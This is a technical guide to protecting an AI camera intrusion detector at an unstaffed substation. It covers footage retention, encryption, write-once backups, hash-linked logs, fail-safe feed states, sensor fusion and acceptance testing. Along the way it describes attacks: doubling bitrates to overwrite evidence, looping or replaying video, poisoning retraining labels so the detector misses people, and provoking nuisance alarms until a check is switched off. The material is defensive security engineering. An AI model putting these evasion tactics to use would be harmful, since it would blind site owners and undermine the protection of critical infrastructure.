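Suppose an intruder enters the site and ten days later uses a stolen login to double every camera's bitrate. The recorder will now overwrite the footage of the visit in 10.4 more days instead of 20.9. No deletion command appears in any log, and the picture improves slightly. The switch caps each camera at 8 megabits a second to limit floods, and this cap also keeps the intruder from shortening the history further by raising the bitrate.

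Rain and grainy night footage can have the same effect because they are hard to compress. The owner should therefore calculate retention from a month of measured traffic rather than from the bitrate on the data sheet.

### Keeping the camera's key away from a thief

An unattended camera has to restart without anyone typing a password, so it must have access to its own storage key. A secure chip can hold the key and release it only to firmware with a valid signature, which is much safer than keeping the key in an ordinary file.

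A camera can better protect clips it doesn't need to read again by encrypting each one with a new key, then locking that key with the owner's public key. Only the matching private key, which stays with the owner, can unlock it. The camera then erases its unlocked copy of the clip's key, so neither the camera nor a thief who takes it apart can open the clip.

At the substation, encryption would keep a thief from using the three days of video on a camera's memory card for a replay attack. It wouldn't bring the recording back, though, so the owner needs another copy.

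### A copy the recorder cannot delete

The second copy should be kept in a different location and under a different login. The recorder's account should be able to add files there but not change or delete them. Otherwise, an intruder who takes over the recorder can destroy both copies. Aribilola and colleagues note that ransomware can reach backups too. They recommend storage that nobody can alter, restricted access or a cloud service, together with multi-factor login.

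Copying all the video from the substation would require a constant upload of 48 megabits a second. Copying only the clips that triggered alerts takes far less bandwidth but leaves out every intruder the model missed. A compromise is a continuous low-quality copy, which at 0.2 megabits a second per camera produces about 26 gigabytes a day for all 12 cameras. Distant people may be too small for the detector to find in that copy, though an investigator who knows when to look may still see them. The copy keeps its signatures if the cameras make and sign the low-quality stream themselves, but if the recorder compresses the video again, the original signatures no longer match.

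Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. It is probably the best protection against ransomware and a stolen administrator password, but an attacker who can move the storage system's clock forward may make every lock expire early. The clock therefore needs the same protection as the cameras' clocks.

A locked disk can also fill up. Thirty days of normal video take 15.6 of the substation's 16 terabytes. If the bitrate doubles, the spare space runs out in about 21 hours. The recorder can't delete locked video to make room, so it loses new video. To keep a 30-day lock at the switch's maximum bitrate, the owner needs about 31 terabytes.

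### Linking log entries together

The event log should record alerts, operators' decisions, muted cameras and changed settings. A hash-linked log gives each entry a code that depends on the previous one:

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, Cᵢ is its code, and H is a hash function like the one cameras use to sign video. If somebody changes entry 500, its code and every code after it will no longer match.

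An intruder who controls the log server can change an entry and recalculate all the codes after it, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. The server should therefore include the latest code in the heartbeat it sends to the control room every second. The intruder can then change only entries written since the last heartbeat without causing a mismatch with the codes the control room has received. The codes cannot be used to detect an entry that was false when the server wrote it.

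### Retention alarms and restoration tests

The system should track the age of each camera's oldest video and check for gaps in the rest, because a full-disk alarm is useless on a recorder that is always full. After the bitrate doubles at the substation, the stored history shrinks by a day every day, so an alarm set at 30 days goes off after about 21 hours. Dividing the disk's capacity by the current data rate gives a warning within minutes. Averaging that rate over an hour would avoid false alarms from a short burst of rain.

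Neither alarm shows that the files will open, so several times a year somebody should restore random clips from the second copy to a separate computer, check their signatures and run the detector on them. If 5 percent of the clips are damaged, a sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one damaged clip. The detector's results should match the alerts in the log, apart from small differences if the model has changed. Any other disagreement may mean that someone has altered the clip or the log, or misconfigured the model.

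### When bad clips retrain the model

Suppose the owner retrains the detector on 10,000 stored clips, of which 200 show people at one corner of the fence. An intruder who can edit the labels marks 100 of those 200 as empty. Only 1 percent of the labels are wrong, but half the clips of people at that corner train the model to miss them. Even if the new model misses half the people there, its score on a test set with the same mix of clips falls by only about one percentage point. The owner should therefore test each camera and each stretch of fence separately, using clips that nobody can change through the normal storage system.

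An infrastructure attack can also corrupt training labels indirectly. If the model correctly detects someone but the recorder shows the operator looped footage, the operator may mark the alert as false. The training program might then attach that verdict to the genuine frames the model analyzed. Storing the verdict with a hash of the clip the operator watched prevents this mismatch. Clips from an unverified feed should stay out of training until a person has reviewed them.

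Models also make mistakes without any tampering. The stolen Flock camera's plate detector had mistaken an American flag patch on a motorcycle's saddlebag for a license plate. A model trained on its own labels without human review can learn to repeat such errors.

Even accurately labeled training data can be biased if the system saves only clips that triggered alerts. The recorder eventually overwrites footage of the people the model missed, so that footage can't be used to train the next model. Saving a small random sample of the other clips helps, but at a quiet site very few of them show people, and staged entries are a better source of examples.

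### More copies or less footage

Every backup is another place video can leak from. Suppose each copy has a 5 percent chance of being lost in a year and a 1 percent chance of leaking, all independently. A second copy cuts the chance of losing everything to 0.25 percent but doubles the chance of a leak to about 2 percent. A third lowers the chance of total loss by less than a quarter of a percentage point and adds almost a full point of leak risk. With these invented figures, two copies are a reasonable choice, though the second adds far less protection if both share a password.

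EU data protection law allows an owner to keep footage of identifiable people only for as long as its purpose requires, and under official guidance, keeping it beyond 72 hours needs a stronger justification. A shop with daily staff might find a theft within that time. At the substation, where crews come a few times a month, damage could go unnoticed for two weeks, which is a good reason to keep video longer. Flock keeps footage for 30 days by default.

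Saved evidence can remain useful after the original video is deleted. Flock Safety lets customers download a sworn statement with a license plate image during the retention period, and directs them to a separate validation tool for images they saved earlier without a statement. The substation's owner could keep the hashes after deleting the video. The hashes can confirm that a saved clip is unchanged, but nobody can rebuild the video from them. At one 32-byte hash per camera every two seconds, 12 cameras produce about 6 gigabytes of hashes a year.

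Deletion also has to cover every copy. The owner can encrypt each day's video with its own key and destroy the key when the retention period ends, which makes all the copies unreadable. An attacker who destroys the key early would also make the video unreadable, so the owner needs a spare copy of the key, held under separate control and destroyed on the same date. The write-once lock should expire on that date too.

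Removing a person's name from an old entry in the hash-linked log breaks the chain, so it is better to put a random identifier in the log and keep the names in a separate file, where the owner can delete them.

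## Combining infrastructure checks with the AI's decisions, and testing the result

A substation can have signed video, checked clocks and a protected archive and still mislead its operator, who sees only what the screen shows. The system has to turn the results of all its checks into one message per camera. The central rule is that it may report that nothing happened only for video that is present, genuine, current and showing the intended scene:

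report "nobody" only if present AND genuine AND current AND right view AND the model found nobody

The system can report a person even if none of the first four conditions is met, because missing an intruder is much worse than investigating a false alert. A check that has crashed or has not finished counts as failed.

### Three feed states

The substation's guarantee uses a single "unverified" warning for missing, old and altered video. A separate warning for missing video would be better, because old or altered video may still show an intruder.

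| | Verified | Unverified | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Video passes every check | Video arrives but has failed a check or not completed one | No usable video arrives within the timeout |
| AI output | "Person" or "nobody" | "Person" or "unknown" | "Unknown" |
| Operator's message | An alert with a clip, or the number of frames analyzed | "Camera 4 unverified: view has moved" | "Camera 4 lost since 02:14:05" |
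| Response at the substation | After an alert, view the clip, call the police and send a crew | Treat any detection as an alert. Otherwise look at neighboring cameras and other sensors, and send a crew if nothing explains the fault | Look at the same evidence, and send a crew at once if two neighboring cameras are lost |

Every feed should start as unverified when equipment restarts. It should lose its verified status as soon as a check raises a warning, and regain it only after every check has passed for perhaps ten seconds and the model has adjusted to the picture. A daily summary should include the uncertain time, for example "nobody for 23 hours 40 minutes, unknown for 20 minutes".

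Designers of industrial controls face a similar choice about what a system under attack should output. *FR3 System Integrity* (하늘이데아, 2026), a blog post about a cybersecurity rule for ships, lists three permitted options: switching off, holding the last good value, or going to a fixed safe output. Holding the last value may suit a valve, but it is the worst choice for an AI monitor because that value is nearly always "nobody". The monitor should instead go to a fixed output of "unknown".

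### Locking doors, stopping machines or sending a guard

Automatic locks suit a storeroom or a data center at night, where they can keep an intruder out, but they must not trap anyone. A reactor design document from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, specifies alarmed emergency exits with locks that still let people out promptly. An attacker could also cover a camera to trigger the automatic locks and shut staff out of a room.

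In a factory where a camera watches for people near a robot, the robot should stop if the camera's feed can't be verified, since a stationary robot is usually safe. But if it stops often, people may bypass the safety function. *Safety of machinery*, a technical report from the British standards body BSI, gives the example of an attack that affects a machine's availability and leads someone to do this. Some machines are also dangerous when they stop, such as a crane with a load in the air. At the substation, disconnecting the transformers whenever a camera fails would let anyone cause a blackout by putting a bag over one of the cameras.

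Sending a guard does no harm to bystanders or equipment, but it is slow. It works only if

detection time + time to view the clip + travel time < time the intruder needs

At the substation, a crew takes a little over an hour to arrive. An intruder who can damage a transformer in ten minutes will be gone by then, however good the detection is. The owner can add barriers, arrange for somebody closer to respond, or accept that the system will mostly limit the damage and record who caused it. Floodlights and a loudspeaker are a sensible first response because they act within seconds and cause little trouble if the alarm is false.

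### Failures that disable two defenses at once

Suppose each of two cameras is down 1 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01 percent of the time. If a share β of each camera's failures comes from equipment they have in common, the chance that both are down is roughly

βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both fail is 0.11 percent, about 11 times as high as if the failures were independent. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a shared fault disables both. The formula describes accidents, and an attacker can do more damage by targeting the shared equipment directly.

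| Two defenses | What they share | What can disable or deceive both | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighboring cameras | A network switch | One tripped breaker | Connect alternate cameras to two switches on separate circuits |
| The AI model and the program that checks its feeds | A server | One crash or stolen password | Run the checks on a second computer |
| All the freshness checks | A time source | One false clock | Compare the site's time with the control room's |
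| Video alerts and door alarms | An Internet link | One flood | Add a cellular link |
| All 12 cameras | Firmware | One unpatched flaw | Add a sensor from another manufacturer |

The second row is easy to overlook. If the AI server runs the feed checks, an intruder who takes it over can make it falsely report 12 verified feeds, and a frozen server may leave the last good status on the screen. The small computer that runs the substation's fallback detector during power cuts could run the feed checks the rest of the time. The server would forward each signed document it receives, and the small computer would repeat the signature, counter and clock checks. It could also check each camera's view using the low-quality stream the camera already produces for the off-site copy.

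An intruder who controls the server could forward genuine documents and still lie about what the model found. The fallback detector is a partial defense because it can look for people in the low-quality streams, but it will miss distant people.

### Evidence that does not come from a camera

The NRC's draft guide *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023) recommends combining sensors that work in different ways, so that an intruder has to defeat two methods at the same time.

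A door contact is the simplest sensor to check a camera against. The NRC draft describes a magnetic switch that raises an alarm when a door moves more than 2.5 centimeters or when somebody tries to hold the switch closed with another magnet. If the contact reports an open door while the camera shows it shut, the system should mark the camera's feed as unverified. The contact detects nothing until an intruder reaches the door, so it will miss somebody who goes straight to the transformers.

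Radar locates moving objects on open ground, even in darkness and fog, but it can mistake rain, branches and animals for people. The NRC draft also warns that large transformers can disturb some kinds of sensor, so a substation owner should try a radar on site before buying it.

A thermal camera detects body heat without a lamp, which helps in darkness and against some disguises. But if its video crosses the same network with the same protections as ordinary video, anyone who can replay the ordinary video can probably replay the thermal video too.

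Losing a sensor can be evidence of an attack. Horowitz (2026), in *Topical Report for DMA*, points out that one act can eliminate a sensor, and asks whether the loss could count as a detection and how guards would then work out the direction of the attack. At the substation, the overlapping views of neighboring cameras help guards determine that direction.

Combining sensors can also weaken security. To reduce false alarms, a designer may have the system send an alert only when both the radar and the camera detect an intruder. An attacker who loops the camera's video can then suppress a correct radar detection, because the looped video won't show the intruder. The system should therefore let the camera feed cancel a radar detection only while that feed is verified. Even then, it should send the operator any radar track that moves steadily from the fence toward the equipment, since a hijacked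 camera can produce a feed that passes every check.

### Field tests of combined sensors

The most relevant field evidence comes from Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), a program developed by Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory. DMA combines detections from radar, video and other sensors to distinguish purposeful movement, such as a person walking, from other movement, such as a branch swaying. It determines when sensors must agree and when one sensor's detection is enough. According to Sandia National Laboratories (2023), radar and video produced about 5,000 alarms on one rainy day at a fenced test site, while the combined system produced no nuisance alarms.

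*Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026) reports tests in which people walked, ran, crawled on hands and knees, and crawled on their bellies through a zone outside a fence. The system detected all 35 attempts of each kind. The team recorded nuisance alarms for only 28 hours, which is too short to establish a low rate. Even zero nuisance alarms in that time would be consistent with a rate of up to 2.6 a day.

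The same presentation gives results from 95 drone flights. The researchers combined each of three radars with a passive receiver that listens for drones' radio signals. The receiver alone detected 25 percent of flights and gave no nuisance alarms.

| Radar | Detected by radar alone | Detected by the combination | Daily nuisance alarms, radar alone | Daily nuisance alarms, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
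| Magos | 23% | 42% | 60 | 2 |
| EchoGuard | 54% | 67% | 509 | 4 |
| EchoShield | 80% | 88% | 33 | 2 |

If a detection by either sensor counted and the two sensors' misses were independent, the combinations would detect about 42, 66 and 85 percent. The actual figures are close to these, so detection improved about as much as it should with any second, independent sensor. The drop in nuisance alarms is more impressive than the gain in detection.

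None of these results shows how the system copes with an infrastructure attack. *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) explains that most of the code was still in development and not ready for a cybersecurity analysis. Under the plan, several agencies would try to cross the detection zone unnoticed, and this assessment was due to finish in June 2026.

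Another Sandia project, on solar equipment, combines cyber and physical evidence. T&D World's *Sandia National Laboratories’ Research Team Develop AI Algorithms to Detect Physical Issues* reports that tests at a New Mexico solar farm began in summer 2024. An earlier version analyzed network and physical data separately before comparing the results. A project member told R&D World that analyzing both in one model detects linked events faster. That may apply to cameras too, but nobody appears to have published a field test of an AI camera system that combines signatures, clock checks, view checks and a separate sensor.

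### How false alarms get a check switched off

Suppose the substation runs three checks on each camera, for missing video, false or old video, and a changed view. If each gives 0.1 false alarms per camera per week, the site's total is

12 × 3 × 0.1 = 3.6 false alarms a week

That rate is tolerable at one site, but an operator who handles 50 such sites would get 180 a week, or more than one an hour. It also breaks the substation's guarantee of at most one per camera per month, because 0.3 per camera per week is about 1.3 a month.

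Requiring two checks to agree before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms, but it would miss attacks that trigger only one check. A looped recording may trigger only the signature check, and a turned camera only the view check. Each check therefore has to raise alarms on its own, so their false alarms add up and count against one shared allowance. The 3.5-second timeout already uses 0.55 false alarms a month, which leaves 0.45 for everything else. The edge-based view check gave about 14 a month, far more than that. Its threshold needs adjusting on site, and if that fails, the owner has to relax the limit openly instead of letting operators ignore the warnings.

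Nuclear sites tolerate far more alarms. The NRC draft's goal is at most one false alarm and one nuisance alarm per zone per day, which would allow 168 alarms a week if each of the substation's cameras were a zone. Those sites have staff in their alarm stations around the clock and guards nearby.

An attacker could exploit this weakness by shining a flashlight into camera 4 from outside the fence every night for two weeks. After the crew drives out twice and finds nothing, the operator asks the installer to switch off the view check. The attacker then turns the camera. An earlier Sandia report on DMA, Russell's *Deliberate Motion Analytics Fused Radar and Video Test Results*, warns that frequent nuisance alarms make detection much less effective.

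Four rules make this harder:

- Muting a check silences the sound but leaves the feed unverified.
- Muting ends automatically after eight hours, and renewing it takes a second person's approval.
- Tamper and connection alarms stay on during maintenance, as the NRC draft recommends for sensors that are letting authorized people through.
- The operator records a cause for every alarm, and repeated alarms at one camera lead to a daytime inspection.

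The last rule relies on Horowitz's distinction between nuisance alarms, which have a known, harmless cause such as an animal, and false alarms, which have no identifiable cause. A false alarm may point to a fault in that part of the perimeter.

Merging repeated messages also reduces the load, but an attacker can exploit that too. If the software shows a recurring fault only once, an attacker can trigger it in the afternoon so that it produces no new message that night. The software should keep the merged message on the screen with a running count, and show a new one if a different check fails or a neighboring camera reports a fault.

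### The finished substation

The finished site still has 12 cameras, wired alternately to two switches on separate circuits. Each switch has its own battery. Each camera signs its video and sends it over an authenticated connection directly to the AI server. The recorder gets a separate copy, so an intruder who takes over the recorder cannot change what the model analyzes. Clips shown to the operator go through the same signature check.

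A second computer repeats the checks and runs the fallback detector. One radar covers the yard, and a contact sensor monitors the control building's door. Each has its own authenticated connection. Heartbeats and alerts travel over the Internet and a cellular link, and the control room raises an alarm if nothing arrives over either link for 3.5 seconds.

The AI server shuts down during a power cut. The cameras draw 120 W, the two switches 80 W, the second computer 25 W, the recorder and gateway 50 W, and the radar perhaps 30 W. That makes 305 W, or 1,220 Wh over four hours. To allow for losses and a reserve, the batteries together need to hold about 1,800 Wh.

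The times below include the two seconds a warning takes to reach the operator, except when the control room itself notices the silence.

| Attack | What raises the warning | Time to warning | What remains undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | The battery unit reports that the mains has failed. If the batteries fail too, the heartbeats stop | About 2 seconds, or 4 if the whole site goes silent | Up to 15 percent of entries, which the fallback detector may miss, and everything once the batteries are empty |
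| Flooding | Missing frames or rising frame age | About 5.5 seconds | Interruptions too short to trigger the rule, and anyone whom the radar and the other cameras also miss |
| Replay | The connection rejects the frames, or the signed time and counter are old | 4.7 to 5.5 seconds | Video that a hijacked camera signs itself, or a convincing screen in front of the lens |
| Turned camera | Four failed view checks in a row | About 6 seconds | A shift of under 20 pixels, or about 0.3 meters of fence at a distance of 30 meters |
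| False clock on a camera | The signed time disagrees with the receiver's clock | Up to 4.7 seconds | Errors below about 1.2 seconds |

All five meet the ten-second limit in theory, but this depends on the settings chosen earlier, such as how often the cameras sign their video. A camera that turns very slowly might take minutes to trigger a warning, but it would still show nearly all of its assigned strip when the warning came.

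The replay row has the most serious gap. If an intruder controls a camera's firmware, the site relies on the radar, the door contact and the neighboring cameras. But the intruder may also control those cameras if they run the same firmware.

### What the standards require

Two families of standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) apply to a system like this. IEC 62676 covers video surveillance, and IEC 62443 covers the cybersecurity of industrial control systems.

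The general requirements for video systems date from 2013. In *BVMS*, a document by the manufacturer Bosch, Verhaeg (2019) restates them and claims that Bosch's software can meet the highest of the four security grades. At grades 3 and 4, the system must report the failure of an essential function within 100 seconds and keep its clocks within 10 seconds of the correct time. An intruder running at 4 meters a second covers 400 meters in 100 seconds, and a clock 10 seconds off would fail the substation's freshness check. A system can comply with the standard and still miss the owner's limits, so the contract needs to include those limits.

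Other requirements are more useful. Operators must be able to tell alarms, faults and tampering apart, and at grade 4 the system must monitor its power supplies. The software must also label video as live or replayed, but the label shows only which button the operator pressed, so looped video on a live channel would still be labelled "live".

According to IEC (2013), the standard does not set requirements for installation or testing, and it excludes the installation of remotely monitored systems that a detector activates. The owner of an unstaffed substation should ask the installer which standard covers installing such a system. A separate part, IEC 62676-4, covers planning and validation. Euro Security's *IEC 62676-4:2025 Sets a New Benchmark for Video Surveillance Systems* (2026) reports that a new edition replaced the 2014 one in October 2025.

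IEC (2026) added a part on AI, IEC 62676-6, to its IEC 62676 standard on February 18, 2026. It sets out how to test and grade video analysis, including perimeter intrusion detection, which gives buyers a successor of sorts to the British benchmark that shut down. Its published scope lists difficulties such as extreme weather, partly hidden targets and camera shake, but doesn't mention missing or replayed video, so buyers could probably learn little from a good grade about how a system handles either.

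IEC 62443 addresses this problem more directly. It requires that a system can verify that its security functions work and report when they don't, according to the paraphrase in The Art of Service's *IEC 62443 62443-3-3-FR3-SR-3-3*. At the substation, the control room could meet this requirement by cutting one camera's video for five seconds at a random time each week and confirming that a warning appears. Another requirement, "deterministic output", covers what a component does when it can no longer operate normally. ELOT's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft European amendment, would modify the clauses on both subjects, so a buyer should specify which edition applies.

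### Four kinds of acceptance test

The owner should authorize every test in writing, listing the equipment the testers may touch and naming someone who can stop the work. The control room must know when testing starts, and somebody should watch the area in person, because a real intruder could arrive during a test.

*Staged faults* are tests on the real site. Testers switch off a breaker, unplug a camera, cover a lens, turn a mounting, or set one camera's clock wrong, and time how long the warning takes to appear on the operator's screen. They should then repeat some of these faults while a colleague crosses the fence, because the guarantee is about a person entering during an attack. A system that passes the fault and intruder tests separately can still fail when both happen at once. For instance, a burst of fault messages might push the intruder alert off the screen.

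Testers should replay recorded footage on a test network, because replaying it on the live one would leave the site unmonitored. For this, the owner needs a spare camera and switch, and a computer with the same software and settings as the AI server. Testers can then play unsigned video, old signed video and signed video from the wrong camera without anyone having to climb anything. At ten seconds each, 3,000 replays take a little over eight hours.

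*Crossings by a real person* test the model and the whole alert chain. Substitutes can give misleading results. In the DMA tests, Russell's plan replaces crawling intruders with a 12-inch aluminum sphere on a line, because the sphere reflects less radar than a crawling person. That makes it a demanding test for a radar, but a person detector isn't designed to report a metal ball.

The NRC draft recommends finding the weakest spot in each segment and the kind of movement most likely to go undetected, and testing segments in random order so that the same one is not always tested in morning light. It is also useful to test in bad weather. Russell plans to determine whether the sensor or the algorithm caused each miss. The substation's testers should also consider the network, the alert rule and the operator as possible causes.

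*Recovery drills* show whether the system returns to a safe state after a fault, which the first three tests do not.

### What 30 successes prove

Thirty tests without a miss sound convincing, but they are consistent with a system that misses nearly one intruder in ten. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that the result does not rule out at 95 percent confidence is

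m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system passes all 30 detection tests, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This is the reasoning behind the NRC draft's rule that 30 successes out of 30 show a detection rate of 90 percent. Horowitz describes the same rule in the previous revision, which was still current in April 2026.

| Tests | Misses | Highest miss rate not ruled out |
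|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 35 | 0 | 8.2% |
| 40 | 1 | 11.3% |
| 50 | 2 | 12.1% |
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The draft also accepts 39 successes out of 40 and 48 out of 50, which don't quite show 90 percent detection at that confidence. That would take 46 tests with one miss or 61 with two. Allowing a second attempt weakens the test further. A system that misses 10 percent of intruders has a 4 percent chance of detecting 30 out of 30, but its chance of passing rises to 9 percent if it gets ten more tests after a single miss.

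These figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble a real intrusion. Thirty crossings by the same person on one sunny afternoon are closer to one test repeated 30 times. The draft also lets an owner instead run one demanding test on each segment every week and accept 50 successes in a year. This provides slightly weaker statistical evidence but covers every season.

The owner also cannot combine results from easy and hard cases. Sandia's 140 successful detections across four kinds of movement would rule out a miss rate above 2.1 percent if all four were equally hard to detect. But an intruder who knows which movement is hardest to detect will choose it, so the relevant upper limit is 8.2 percent, based on the 35 attempts at that movement alone.

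At the substation, 30 tests for each of the five attacks make 150 tests, or about 12 hours of work at five minutes each. Repeating all 150 on every camera would take 150 hours. It is more practical to spread the 30 tests of each camera attack across the 12 cameras, with at least two on each. If someone forgot to turn on signing on a camera, for example, the fault will appear every time, so one test on that camera will find it. The view check and the person detector fail unpredictably, so they need more tests. Supporting the owner's promise of 95 percent detection still requires 59 crossings without a miss.

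### Recovery drills

The first drill is to cut the mains, let the batteries run down and restore the power. Every feed should stay unverified until its camera has the right time, settings and view. The AI server should fetch the missing video from the memory cards. In Verhaeg's account of grade 4, a system that cannot resume with its previous settings must log the failure and tell an operator. The owner might aim to have 12 feeds verified within five minutes of the power returning.

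Other drills should cover slower repairs. Staff can practice rebuilding the AI server from its backup on spare hardware, replacing a camera and registering its new certificate, or revoking a certificate as if a thief had copied the key. A few drills should surprise the operator, with a supervisor ready to cancel any call to the police.

The NRC draft requires a new set of performance tests after every repair or outage. Running fifty-nine test crossings after each cable repair would be excessive at a site that crews visit a few times a month. After routine work, one crossing and one staged fault on each affected camera should be enough. A change to the model, the firmware or the alert rules should require the full set.
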